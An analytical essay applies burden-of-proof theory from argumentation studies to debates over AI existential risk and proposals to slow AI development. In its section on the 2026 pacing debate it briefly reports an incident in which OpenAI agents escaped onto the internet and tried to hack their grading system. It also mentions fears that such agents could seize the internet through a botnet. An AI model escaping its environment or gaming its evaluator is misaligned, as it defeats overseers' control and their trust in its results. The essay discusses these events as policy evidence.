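LeCun made claims of his own as well as expressing doubt, and he owed a defence of each one. He told The Hub that making AI safe was "just another engineering problem", and that engineers would build machines with no desire to dominate anybody. If some people used AI to do harm, he expected the more numerous and better-funded good people to have more powerful AI. He agreed that large language models of the current kind were "intrinsically unsafe", but he bet that they would disappear within five years, by the middle of 2028. He also had a design for a safe replacement. According to Video Highlight's *Munk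 Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, a machine-made summary of the recording, he said in the debate that the replacement would act only to meet set objectives within safety constraints, and that engineers could build in emotions such as empathy.

Mitchell's position is harder to classify. She told The Hub that nobody can know what AI will be like in 500 years, and that she saw no evidence that it would soon be able to replace people in every part of their lives. These are statements of doubt, but she also asserted that present systems have no agency or desires, that society has layers of complexity that protect it from sudden shocks, and that AI would therefore not be an existential threat. To defend her claim about agency, she would now have to address the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents got onto the internet on their own. She could argue that they were still tools carrying out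 an assignment.

Mitchell's arguments also had conclusions that she had to defend. Swoboda and colleagues restate three popular arguments against worrying about existential risk as explicit premises and conclusions. One of them, the Distraction Argument, closely matches Mitchell's complaint in the debate that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harms AI is already doing. Someone who makes this argument must show that attention to one danger reduces attention to the other. She must also show that the distant danger is small enough to neglect, which was the question before the audience.

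So the dispute was mixed, and all four speakers had claims to defend, but the two opponents' claims differed. LeCun thought human-level AI was coming and people would make it safe, while Mitchell thought it was not coming in the foreseeable future. If one of them had failed to defend a claim, the other's case could have survived.

Mitchell's restriction to the foreseeable future is legitimate. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser recommend clearly limiting a standpoint so that one doesn't have to defend more than one believes. But the motion mentioned no date, and research that leads to a catastrophe in 2100 would still have posed a threat. Even a complete defence of Mitchell's narrower claim would therefore not have refuted the motion.

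### How the motion assigned the roles

Van Eemeren and Houtlosser would look first at the conventions of the setting to decide who had the burden of initiative. In a formal debate, the side that supports the motion begins, so Tegmark spoke first. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser's account of the pragmatic status quo supports this convention. Someone who puts forward a motion expects opposition, so the motion has no presumption in its favour, and its supporters should start.

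The result is different if the relevant premises are those the speakers shared with the audience. Two thirds of the audience agreed with the motion before anyone spoke. LeCun and Mitchell were therefore making the claim that surprised most people in the hall, and on this view they should have gone first. The theory can't settle the order unless we first decide whether the audience was a party to the discussion or was only watching it.

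The organisers' wording also determined how much each side had to prove. Rudyard Griffiths, the moderator, told Mitchell in her interview that they had deliberately set "a high bar" by asking about an existential risk. The motion did set a high bar for how bad the outcome had to be, since a disaster that killed one person in a hundred might not have counted. But it said only that AI *poses a threat*, so it set a low bar, or none, for how likely that outcome had to be. In his closing speech, as Video Highlight summarises it, Tegmark treated any chance above zero as enough.

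On that reading, LeCun had already lost, because he accepted a risk above zero. According to von Wendt, LeCun put the risk at about that of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which Tegmark took to be 1 in 100 million. A 1 in 100 million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 expected deaths, and few people would call a product that had killed 80 people a threat to humanity. LeCun and Tegmark could have agreed on that number and still voted differently, because they disagreed about what the motion meant. A voter who thought the risk was 5% might also have rejected the motion because it seemed to say that AI would probably kill everyone.

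Suppose the organisers had chosen the motion "Superintelligence can be built safely". With the same evidence, LeCun would have had to speak first and defend his design. He admitted to The Hub that nobody had built it and that "we don't know if it works". In the actual debate this weakened his reply to his opponents' case, but under the new motion it would have weakened the main argument for the motion. Bengio and Tegmark could have limited themselves to asking how he knew that the constraints would hold in a machine much smarter than its makers.

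The new motion doesn't quite reverse the teams, though. Tegmark told The Hub that he hoped for an amazing future "with advanced AI that we control", so he presumably thinks safe superintelligence is possible. For him to oppose the motion, the organisers would have to change "can be built safely" to something like "will be built safely if companies carry on as they are". Mitchell would be uncomfortable on either side, since she doubts people know what they mean by superintelligence. A motion can therefore affect who counts as an opponent as well as who speaks first.

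Under pragma-dialectics, the order of defence shouldn't matter too much, because each speaker must eventually defend what they assert, whatever the motion. In Toronto, each speaker had six minutes for an opening statement, so the order delayed LeCun's case by six minutes. Order matters more in a newspaper article or a legislative hearing, where the side that speaks first may use up the available space or time and the other side may never have to give its reasons.

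### Three fallacious moves

Van Eemeren and Houtlosser expect people to argue in ways that favour their own side, and see nothing wrong with this as long as the arguers follow the rules. Some of the moves they count as fallacies give an arguer a lighter burden of proof than the arguer's claims deserve, or give the other side a heavier one.

When Griffiths suggested that AI might make people extinct as creative beings, Mitchell replied, "It's not going to be a post-human world. I don't believe that." The first sentence is a forecast, which she would have to defend, and the second reports only what she doesn't believe. If a critic had challenged the forecast and she had retreated to the disbelief, she would have committed the fallacy of presenting a negative standpoint as mere doubt. Nobody challenged her, so she didn't, and she gave reasons elsewhere in the interview. But the example shows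 how easily a speaker can move between the two without noticing. People do the same when they say there is "no evidence" of a threat and then act as if they had shown there is no threat.

By treating a sudden leap in machine intelligence as the claim he had to refute, LeCun gave his opponents more to defend than they had taken on. He told The Hub that it was science fiction to think someone will switch on a machine one day and find that it has instantly gone far beyond human intelligence. In the debate, too, he argued that the risk was negligible because people would build AI gradually, starting with systems about as smart as a mouse and making sure that each one behaved before going further. This is a fair reply to people who predict a sudden takeover, and Tegmark did talk about machines that improve themselves. But Tegmark's third route to extinction is gradual, with companies and governments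 handing over one decision after another, and Bengio's worry about malicious users doesn't depend on speed.

Von Wendt's summary inflated the claim of an ally, Bengio, by originally giving his estimate of the existential risk as 10% to 50%. Bengio wrote in the comments that the figure was for the chance of superhuman AI, not of catastrophe, and that he had got it from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop. If the mistake had stood, people could have asked him to defend a risk estimate he had never given.

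**Exploiting unclarity about the status quo.** According to Video Highlight, Tegmark began his rebuttal by saying that 67% of the audience already considered AI an existential threat, and asked his opponents for extraordinary evidence that it was not. He thus turned Andreessen's maxim around. A commenter on von Wendt's post accused Tegmark of reversing the burden of proof. The accusation is only half right, because LeCun and Mitchell had taken a standpoint and Tegmark was entitled to ask them to defend it. But he wasn't entitled to treat the audience's opinion as a premise his opponents shared, and then use it to hold them to a higher standard of proof than his own. Mitchell could have appealed to a different status quo, because she argued that researchers had been wrongly predicting superintelligent machines since the 1950s.

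Tegmark also wanted companies to prove that powerful systems are safe before deploying them, as drug companies must persuade regulators before selling a medicine. This is a proposal about the law, not a fallacy, and he supported it by arguing that biotechnology is thriving partly because people trust its products. But he couldn't rely on his proposed rule to win the debate about whether AI is dangerous.

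Speakers can also avoid a burden of proof by presenting a claim as self-evident or by giving a personal guarantee. Both sides came close to this in their interviews. Tegmark called it "pretty obvious" that things could end badly for a species that nobody needs and is no longer in control. LeCun said he was not worried because he had a solution. Both men also had arguments, but a listener who accepted these remarks alone would have been relying only on the speakers' confidence.

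### Do ordinary people object to evasion?

These rules would be of little use if most people thought it reasonable to refuse to defend a claim. *I Don't Have Anything To Prove Here* (2002) reports an experiment on this with 70 Dutch secondary-school pupils aged 17 and 18, none of whom had studied argumentation. They read 32 short dialogues and rated how reasonable the last speaker's reply was, from 1 (very unreasonable) to 7 (very reasonable).

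In 16 of the dialogues, the last speaker said that only the other person had the burden of proof. These 16 dialogues were of four kinds, with four of each.

| Kind of dispute | Example | Is the refusal a fallacy? |
|---|---|---|
| Accusation | Anita tells Robert to prove that he did not cheat on her | No, because he can hardly prove it |
| New plan | Peter wants to keep the speed limit at 120 km/h and Eric wants 150 | Yes, though Peter has the status quo on his side |
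| Accepted belief | Ellen thinks English is easier than French for Dutch pupils, and John disagrees | Yes, though most people agree with Ellen |
| Neutral | Mrs Van Dyck thinks Adams is unsuitable for parliament, and Mr Williams disagrees | Yes |

The other 16 dialogues were for comparison. Ten were plainly reasonable, and the rest contained fallacies from earlier studies, such as personal attacks. The researchers used equally blunt language in the reasonable dialogues so the pupils wouldn't mark the evasions down just for sounding rude. They also hid who had spoken first where they could, in case the pupils thought whoever starts an argument should defend it first.

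The pupils gave the reasonable dialogues an average rating of almost 5.7. They rated Robert's kind of refusal about as highly but judged the refusals in the other three kinds of dispute unreasonable. They were less strict when the person refusing was defending existing policy or a common belief than when the dispute was neutral. Half of the pupils read versions in which the speaker gave an excuse, such as that the other person was the one proposing a new plan, but the excuses made no significant difference.

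The results fit pragma-dialectics well. These pupils found refusing to give reasons somewhat more acceptable when the speaker had the status quo on their side, but still not reasonable. This counts against both an AI company that thinks it need not argue that AI is safe because its industry already exists, and a campaigner who thinks she need not argue that superintelligence is dangerous because it doesn't exist yet.

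A company might reply that it is in Robert's position, accused of endangering everyone and unable to prove that its technology will never cause a catastrophe. The comparison is partly right, since no test can rule out every future disaster. But Robert has almost nothing he could show Anita, whereas a company has training records, test results and reports of past failures. It can't refuse to produce these just because a complete proof is impossible. Even Robert has to answer any specific evidence that Anita offers.

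The experiment tested only seventy pupils from one country, who rated two-line arguments about speed limits and infidelity, in which they had no stake. People may be much more forgiving when the person evading the question is on their own side. The pupils also judged only whether a reply was reasonable, not who should win, so the results don't show whether refusing to defend a claim would have lost either side votes in Toronto.

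### Shared premises between strangers

The burden of initiative depends on premises that the parties share. The interviews suggest that the four scientists shared more of these premises than their votes implied. LeCun and Bengio both expected machines to reach human-level intelligence. All four accepted that people would use AI to do harm, and Bengio, Tegmark and Mitchell all looked to governments to regulate it.

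The most useful shared premise was about safety. LeCun told The Hub that "we have to develop technology in ways that makes it safe", and that if engineers found they couldn't make a superintelligent system safe, they would not build it. He gave the example of nuclear-powered cars and rockets, which people in the 1950s took seriously and then abandoned as too dangerous. Tegmark also thinks that nobody should build a system that can't be made safe. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser consider a conclusion reasonable when one party reaches it from what the other has conceded. If LeCun accepts that people should build superintelligence only if it is safe, then a developer who shares his view and goes ahead is committed to the standpoint that their system is safe, and must defend it if challenged.

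This puts the burden of proof for a particular system on its developer without anyone having to decide what the status quo is, which neither Whately's nor Rescher's theory could do. But it binds only people who have accepted the premise, and a developer could reject the premise by saying that some risk of disaster is worth taking. It also leaves the standard of proof open. LeCun would be satisfied if each system behaved well before engineers built a slightly more capable one, while Tegmark wants approval from independent experts before a company can sell anything.

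On other points the speakers took different things for granted. LeCun assumed that engineers make a technology safe as they develop it, as they did with jet engines. Tegmark assumed that the makers of dangerous products must convince a regulator first. Each could therefore see the other as upsetting the status quo. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser partly admit this problem when they say that an accusation or a proposal is likely to conflict with the shared premises, "or at least" with what the listener supposed them to be. If two people supposed different things, each may sincerely think that the other should defend their position first. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser objected to Rescher that people often disagree about what the status quo is, and the same objection applies to their own theory.

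They have a better answer to it than he does, because people can find out what they agree on by asking. In their theory, a party who rejects a tacit premise can say so, and the two can then check whether it really was part of the common ground. This could work well for four people with an afternoon to spare, but not for a concert hall audience whose members had no way to object to a premise and whose only recorded commitments were a vote and a willingness to change it. It is even less practical for people reading an article about AI. And if the check reveals that the parties don't agree on a premise, neither can have upset a pragmatic status quo on that point, because there isn't one, so the theory doesn't determine who must defend first.

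Pragma-dialectics also does not provide a decision when both sides have argued and neither has made its case. Each standpoint then remains undefended, and by Feteris's reasoning the failure of one does not support the other. When the voting system broke down in Toronto, Griffiths could call the debate a draw for the time being and send everyone home. But a regulator with a Friday deadline must either allow a model to go on sale or not, so the default has to come from outside pragma-dialectics.

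## Walton's types of dialogue and the 2026 argument over slowing AI development

The Canadian philosopher Douglas Walton thought that different types of dialogue have different rules about proof. In a *persuasion dialogue*, participants test a claim that one of them has made, as scientists do when they debate a hypothesis. In a *deliberation*, a group looks for the best way to solve a practical problem, as a regulator does when it has to choose what to do by a deadline. In *Burden of Proof in Deliberation Dialogs* (2010), Walton argues that nobody in a deliberation has a burden of proof until somebody makes a proposal. If he is right, people who disagree about slowing AI development can't say who has to prove what until they know which type of dialogue they are having.

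### Global and local burdens

Walton divides every dialogue into an opening stage, an argumentation stage and a closing stage. In the opening stage of a persuasion dialogue, the participants fix who has to prove which thesis, and to what standard. This is the *global* burden of proof, which stays the same until the closing stage, when it determines who has won. *Local* burdens attach to single arguments during the argumentation stage and can shift at every move. In a murder trial, the prosecution has the global burden throughout. If the prosecutor produces the defendant's fingerprints from the house, the defence has a local burden to explain them, perhaps by showing that he had visited the day before. The prosecutor then has to answer that explanation.

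Walton calls a mixed dispute simply a *dispute*. If one side can win just by casting doubt, he calls the dialogue a *dissent*. A theist and an atheist are in a dispute, while a theist and an agnostic are in a dissent, which the agnostic wins if the theist's proof fails.

A deliberation opens with a *governing question*, such as where to go for dinner or how to provide health insurance for all Americans. At first people share information and suggest ideas. They may point out weaknesses in their own ideas and strengths in other people's, and they don't have to prove anything yet. Once someone recommends an option as the best, a persuasion dialogue begins within the deliberation, and that person has to defend the option or withdraw it. At the end, the group adopts the proposal with the strongest arguments, so a proposal with a fairly weak case can win if the others are weaker.

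Godden and Wells (2022) think in *Burdens of Proposing* that this demands too little of people at the start. They distinguish *proposing* an option, which presents it as something the group could do, from *recommending* it, which presents it as what the group should do. The recommender has the heavier burden, but a proposer must still be able to show, if asked, that the option is possible. People do challenge suggestions that strike them as fantastical, and they expect an answer. The distinction is useful for AI because many objections to a slowdown are that nobody could bring one about, rather than that it would be a mistake.

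### The insurance debate

Walton's main example is a debate in the Rhode Island legislature about no-fault car insurance, under which each driver's own insurer pays for injuries no matter who caused the accident. Supporters said premiums were too high and no-fault would reduce them. Opponents said it wouldn't, and that good drivers would be paying for bad ones.

Walton turns this into an imaginary dialogue. The supporter proposes no-fault insurance because the rates are too high, and the opponent asks how he can prove that it would lower them. He asks how she can prove that it would not, and they argue over whether he has to prove his claim. He then accuses her of claiming that no-fault would fail to lower the rates. She denies saying so, and he replies that her argument depends on that claim anyway.

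The supporter and the opponent are really disagreeing about whether they are in a dispute or a dissent. The opponent has something to prove if she has claimed that the rates would stay high, but not if she has only asked for evidence. The supporter has a local burden either way, because he made the proposal and eventually admits that his reason for it is that the rates would fall. In the actual legislature, the opponents did claim that premiums would not fall, so they had a burden too.

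The opponents were also defending the existing system, and Whately would have given them the presumption for that before anyone compared costs. Walton considers whether it should give them an advantage. He accepts that an only slightly better system might not be worth the trouble of introducing, but he treats this as an ordinary argument about the cost of changing, which the opponents have to make. If no-fault saved each driver $40 a year and the changeover cost each driver $100 once, the change would pay for itself in two and a half years, and the opponents would get no further credit for defending what already exists.

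People who want AI development to continue at full speed therefore can't rely on the fact that it is already happening. They can still point to the harm a slowdown would do, including delays to medical advances, and that harm might be very large.

### Contaminated drugs and the precautionary principle

Walton also discusses heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Contaminated imports had killed patients in the United States. A member of a congressional committee complained that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to show at the border that an imported ingredient was unsafe, and suggested that importers should instead have to show that it was safe.

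Walton ultimately analyzes the committee's discussion as a deliberation about the burden of proof itself, that is, about whether the FDA or the importers should have to prove their case. The committee member has proposed an answer, so he has to argue that his rule would work better than the existing one, for example by keeping out contaminated drugs without causing shortages of safe ones. Walton sees no need to treat the discussion as a special kind of deliberation about public danger, in which the importers have a heavy burden of proof from the outset.

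Anyone who says that AI developers should have to prove their models safe is, like the committee member, proposing a rule for regulators to follow, and should explain why it would work better than the alternatives. The same applies to anyone who proposes that regulators allow every model until a critic proves it dangerous.

The precautionary principle seems to set the burden of proof at the opening of a deliberation. In Walton's rough version, the burden falls on whoever advocates an action if it might cause severe or irreversible harm and no conclusive scientific evidence shows that it won't. Regulators used it early on to stop ships from emptying their bilges into the sea, although nobody had enough data to assess the damage. Critics feared it would force inventors to prove their inventions could never do harm.

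Walton proposes dealing with the danger during the argumentation stage. Whoever alleges a serious, irreversible harm must first give a *scintilla* of evidence, meaning at least one supporting argument. Whoever advocates the action must then give evidence that it is safe. How much evidence they need depends on how serious and likely the harm is, and on the action's possible benefits.

This is a reasonable compromise for a new food additive. The manufacturer would have to answer one worrying experiment on rats, but wouldn't have to rule out every imaginable harm. It works less well for superintelligence, because the parties disagree about the likelihood of the harm, which helps set the standard of proof. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 30% will demand much stronger evidence of safety than someone who puts it at 0.01%, even though both are applying Walton's rule correctly.

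### The argument over pacing

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement with 1,171 signatories. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make a slowdown possible, but they didn't yet ask for a slowdown.

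On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned and left the industry. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was genuine but inadequate to the pressure they were under. He said researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend, agreed with him about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for superintelligence.

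Coxon and Hubinger therefore had little to argue about in a persuasion dialogue about the risk. Yet one resigned and the other stayed, and neither decision follows from the 10% figure alone.

Three days after Coxon resigned, Anthropic's chief executive called on companies, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), to slow but not halt the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. One of his reasons was that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The other was the July incident at OpenAI, in which the escaped agents also tried to hack the system grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

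Amodei's plan begins with outside evaluators working inside each company, with access much like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Companies in democracies would then coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would include "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

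Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the September proposal, but President Trump dismissed it two days later, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) describes a different objection from David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that the race was dangerous but objected to letting the companies regulate themselves.

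The table treats these statements as moves in one conversation and applies Walton's rules to each.

| Date | Move | Who has a local burden afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 8 September | Coxon says that OpenAI and Anthropic are "gambling with our lives" | Coxon, for the accusation |
| 9 September | Hubinger accepts the danger but says that Anthropic is trying its best | Hubinger, for his defence of Anthropic and, if anyone challenges it, for his 10% |
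| 11 September | Amodei proposes a slowdown and gives his two reasons | Amodei until he gives his reasons, then anyone who recommends continuing at full speed |
| 11 September | Altman agrees and says OpenAI will match Anthropic's commitment | No change |
| 13 September | Trump says that critics are raising "things that won't happen" and that "whoever wins with AI wins" | Trump, for both claims |
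| 13 September | Sacks says that the companies should slow down without asking for anything in return, and that product liability should discipline them | Sacks, for a rival proposal |
| By 16 September | Zuckerberg opposes a coordinated slowdown | Amodei, if Zuckerberg only doubts the plan; Zuckerberg, if he recommends something else |
| 17 September | Karpf asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself | Amodei, for the companies' part in his plan |
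| November | Amodei says that stopping or pausing development is infeasible and undesirable | Amodei, against anyone who wants a halt |

Trump's first claim is a forecast, so he can't defend it just by pointing to gaps in Amodei's evidence. Amodei had offered much more than a scintilla of evidence, since the OpenAI incident actually happened. The inference from that incident to the capture of the whole internet is less secure, because it depends on how quickly the agents' abilities grow. Trump could have challenged that inference, but saying that the critics' fears won't come true doesn't do so.

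His second claim is a bigger problem for Walton's rule. If the United States slows down and China doesn't, China might gain a lead that nobody could reverse. Someone who regards this as a serious harm needs only a scintilla of evidence for it before Amodei has to show that *slowing down* is safe. Under the rule, each side must therefore show that its own course won't lead to disaster, and they still have to argue about which disaster is worse and more likely.

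Amodei's reply is that a coordinated slowdown need not sacrifice the American lead. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) go further in *How to pace the US frontier*, arguing that even a purely domestic slowdown would hold China back. Chinese companies learn from American models and might steal American methods, and a slowdown would leave them less to learn from or steal. This is a good argument that China would slow somewhat, but it doesn't show that China would slow as much as the United States.

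Amodei has also had to meet a burden he used to place on others. He thought the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023 made little sense because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. The models of that year were so weak that studying them for deception would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks that current models can teach researchers a great deal, and that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Hubinger's admission supports part of this, because a company without a plan needs more time, but it also makes it harder to be confident that a year or two would be enough.

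Sacks and Karpf raise doubt about whether this is a deliberation. Walton distinguishes deliberation, in which participants may have to judge proposals by standards that go against their own interests, from *negotiation*, in which parties with competing interests look for a compromise. Amodei presents a shared problem, and had asked Washington for an exemption from antitrust law so that competitors could coordinate on safety. Sacks responded as if to a company making an offer, and told the companies to stop asking for things. Karpf points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public.

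A legislator can decide how to treat the proposal without working out Amodei's motives. She can ask whether a slowdown would make people safer even if it also helped Anthropic, and she can check his evidence more carefully because of that possible benefit.

Anyone assessing the case for "pacing" AI development will find it hard to know what is being proposed. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that no one knows what the word means, so opponents accuse supporters of wanting things they don't want, and supporters promise benefits that wouldn't materialise. Lifland and colleagues define pacing as moderating when AI systems above a specified level of capability are developed in a given jurisdiction. Amodei uses it to mean giving companies enough time to make their models safe and having outsiders confirm that they have. Zuckerberg could reasonably accept one of these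 proposals and reject the other. By Godden and Wells's standard, supporters who can't describe a workable mechanism haven't yet shown that pacing is possible. Leicht thinks it is much easier to endorse the idea than to defend any particular mechanism.

### Two governing questions

If the governing question is "Should AI development be slowed?", the only proposal is to slow down. Its supporters have a local burden of proof, while their opponents can treat the conversation as a dissent and only raise doubts. If the supporters fail, development continues, even though nobody has had to argue that it should.

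If the question is "What should be done about advanced AI?", continuing at full speed is one of several proposals, which also include Amodei's slowdown, Sacks's reliance on product liability, and the ban that Sanders and Casar want. Anyone who recommends continuing has to show that it is better than the others.

The choice of question can change the result even if nobody's opinion changes. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 40% chance that a slowdown is the best policy, a 35% chance that continuing is, and a 25% chance that product liability alone is. If supporters of a slowdown must show that it is more likely than not to be best, they fail, and development continues. If she instead compares all three policies and picks the one most likely to be best, she picks the slowdown.

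The broader question doesn't always help the people who want to slow down. If the legislator divides the slowdown into two versions and gives each a 20% chance, continuing comes first with 35%. Walton compares the strength of arguments rather than percentages, but he would still need to decide whether two versions of a slowdown count as one proposal or two.

Walton's theory does offer a reason to prefer the broader question. A deliberation is supposed to open with a problem, and people make proposals only later. "Should development be slowed?" already contains a proposal, so it belongs to the argumentation stage. Someone who starts there skips the part in which people consider the options.

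This reason for choosing between the two descriptions is better than any in Whately, because it doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of AI. But it has limits. A legislature often has only one bill in front of it and must vote yes or no, as in Walton's own insurance example. And the question "What should be done about advanced AI?" implies that something needs doing, which Trump could deny. He might say that the real problem for the United States is how to stay ahead of China. In that deliberation a slowdown would seem odd, and Amodei would have to explain how it helped.

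The other participants also favour questions that suit their own answers. Karpf asks *who* should set the pace, which assumes that someone should. In his November essay, Amodei writes that the question was never just whether to build AI but also how. Most of the essay is about how, and a campaigner who thinks nobody should build superintelligence has no answer to a question about the best way to build it. Amodei does give reasons for setting a halt aside, including the danger that authoritarian states would build AI first and his belief that companies can build it safely. The campaigner can challenge those reasons, but first she has to bring the discussion back to whether to build it.

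### Arguing about the argument

People who can't agree on who has the burden of proof can stop and discuss that instead. A discussion about a discussion is a *metadialogue*, a term from Erik Krabbe's *Metadialogues* (2002). Walton's *Solving the Problems of Burden of Proof* (2014) recommends metadialogues for settling such disputes.

Walton has five requirements for a solution. The parties must set the global burden of proof when their disagreement first emerges. They need a way to resolve disputes about the burden at every stage of the dialogue. This method matters most during the argumentation stage, when the burden may shift with each move. The global burden should partly control those local shifts. Finally, the theory must explain how making a presumption affects who has to prove what.

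In a trial these requirements fit together well. If the defence lawyer and the prosecutor disagree about who must explain the fingerprints, they can interrupt the trial to argue about it, and the judge can decide in light of the prosecution's global burden. The requirements fit deliberation less well, because Walton says that a deliberation has no global burden. Nothing fixed at the outset controls the local shifts, so the parties must rely on the rule that whoever makes a proposal defends it. That rule settles the insurance dialogue, where everyone knows who proposed no-fault, but it doesn't settle whether continuing to develop AI is a proposal.

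Krabbe suggests more detailed rules. If one person thinks the other has made an illegitimate move, she can open a metadialogue, in which she has to prove her claim and may use any rules of argument they have already agreed on. If she wins, he takes the move back. Whoever loses has to make up for the interruption, which in a timed debate might mean giving up some speaking time.

Suppose a campaigner asked Trump to justify his forecast, and he replied that it was up to her to prove him wrong. Under Krabbe's rules she could challenge this reply, but she would then have the burden of proving that it was out of order. If Trump had accepted an obligation to defend his standpoint, perhaps by agreeing to a formal debate, she could appeal to that. But he was answering a question from reporters while watching golf, so he and the campaigner would have no agreed rules to support her challenge.

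Krabbe also notes that the parties can disagree about the metadialogue, then about the discussion of that disagreement, and so on without end. Penalizing the loser discourages this, but someone about to lose can escape by moving up another level. He advises anyone who meets such an opponent "to abandon the dialogue!"

### Without a chair

Krabbe uses the 2002 meeting of the International Whaling Commission in Shimonoseki as an example of a metadialogue that went badly. Members disagreed about whether to allow some controlled whaling. Iceland wanted to rejoin as a full member, but said it would stop observing the ban on whaling if the commission didn't permit controlled whaling in due course. The members then argued about whether Iceland could take part, which was a metadialogue, and Norway objected that excluding it was illegal. Iceland might have won a vote, but the chairman refused to hold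 one. Japan's representative demanded a hearing, but other delegates shouted him down, and Iceland was excluded.

The chairman could end the argument without persuading anyone. In the United States, Congress could do the same for AI by passing or rejecting a bill, and the losers would have to live with the result even if they still thought the other side had the burden of proof. Nobody has that power over both the United States and China. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China called the proposal a "Cold War tactic", which is an objection to the proposers' motives. Amodei mentions a new hotline on which the two countries can report AI incidents to each other, but it doesn't give them a way to decide which of them has to justify going on.

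Krabbe also gives a more hopeful example, from Plato's *Protagoras*. Socrates complains that Protagoras's answers are too long and threatens to leave. Their friends suggest several compromises, including an umpire, which Socrates rejects. The two men finally agree to take turns asking and answering questions, and to let the whole audience object if Protagoras strays from the point. They settle the rules by bargaining, without a judge, because both want the conversation to continue.

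AI companies and governments have some reasons to bargain in the same way. The companies want legal permission to coordinate, and the government wants to know what their models can do. A company can also end an argument about who has the burden of proof by accepting the burden itself. Anthropic partly did so when it let in outside evaluators, and Amodei says that a White House accord has since recommended similar steps across the industry.

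An outside judge would still need a standard to apply. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, examines a popular plan under which a company that wants to deploy a model must convince outside auditors that the model won't cause harm or escape human control. If the auditors aren't convinced, the company must stop development until it has dealt with their concerns. The plan therefore provides a clear burden of proof and someone to decide whether the company has met it, both of which the public argument lacks.

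Westover objects that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. The auditors would have to rely on judgements that others could easily dispute, while under strong pressure to let progress continue. He expects companies to carry on dangerously with "a stamp of approval". A strict auditor could avoid this only by rejecting every such model, which amounts to a ban, as does Yampolskiy's standard of proof. Westover also worries that a rule about deployment would take effect too late, like a driver who plans to brake only at the edge of a cliff.

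If the parties can't agree on a judge or a standard, they are left with Krabbe's advice to abandon the dialogue. That would suit Socrates, who could go home, but not Coxon, because the companies he left continue to train models whether or not anyone is arguing with them.

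## Five tests for who bears the burden of proof

The maxim "she who asserts must prove" doesn't by itself settle who bears the burden of proof when people can't agree on a judge. Bodlović shows that it has several meanings. Taken literally, it gives both parties to a mixed dispute a burden. People who quote it at an opponent usually mean that only the opponent has to prove anything, but without a further test to pick out that person, demanding proof is just a tactic. Bodlović's example is Donald Trump, who complained of voter fraud and, when a journalist challenged him, faulted the journalist for not showing that no fraud had occurred.

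Bodlović lists five tests with better reasons behind them. The burden of proof might fall on whoever speaks first, whoever rejects what is widely accepted, whoever makes the positive claim, whoever has better access to the evidence, or whoever is less biased. The tests of access and bias concern the people in the dispute, while the others concern their claims. Suppose a developer says advanced AI is safe and a critic says it is dangerous.

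### Whoever speaks first

Asserting something can mean starting an argument, as a plaintiff starts a lawsuit. Someone who starts an argument takes up other people's time, so it seems fair to expect them to give a reason.

Ordinary readers lean slightly this way. Bailenson and Rips (1997), in *Claim Strength and Burden of Proof*, gave 48 students nine short written arguments on topics such as abortion and college life. In each, two speakers took turns making three claims each, and the students chose the speaker who had "got more to do" to prove their position correct. In the abortion argument, some students read a version in which Ted opened by saying that abortion should be legal, while others read the same claims with Ron opening for the other side. To make the two sides equally convincing, Bailenson (1997), in *Claim Strength and Burden of Proof in Interactive Arguments*, had other students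 rate the claims out of context. He then replaced claims in six of the nine arguments until the sides differed by an average of only 0.16 on a seven-point scale.

The students gave the first speaker the greater burden in 58% of the arguments. This effect is small but unlikely to be luck. The average student picked the first speaker in about 5.2 of nine arguments, compared with the 4.5 expected by chance. Opening claims also lost some of their force when more discussion followed. Students rated them 3.09 out of 7 in isolation, 2.67 in a two-sided argument, and 2.50 when the same speaker went on to support them unopposed. Apparently any further discussion, even in support, makes readers question the opening claim. In an earlier study, *Informal Reasoning and Burden of Proof* (1996), speakers could sometimes reduce their own burden by ending with a challenge such as "What's your evidence?"

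A critic who publishes a warning may therefore meet a little more scepticism than the developer who answers it, especially if the developer ends by demanding the critic's evidence. But the students judged how much work each speaker had left, not who ought to do it. The test also works badly as a rule. The dispute about AI has gone on for years with no agreed first turn, so a journalist can make either side the first speaker by opening the story with a product launch or an open letter. The rule would also penalise whoever first pointed out a danger, while a company that released its model without mentioning safety would have no burden of proof.

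### Whoever rejects what is widely accepted

Asserting can also mean challenging what most people believe or value. The usual reason for this test, which Rescher accepts, is that a widely held belief probably has some merit. Philosophers have reached opposite results with the test in disputes about God. Some have put the burden on believers alone, while Pascal's wager suggests that it belongs to atheists.

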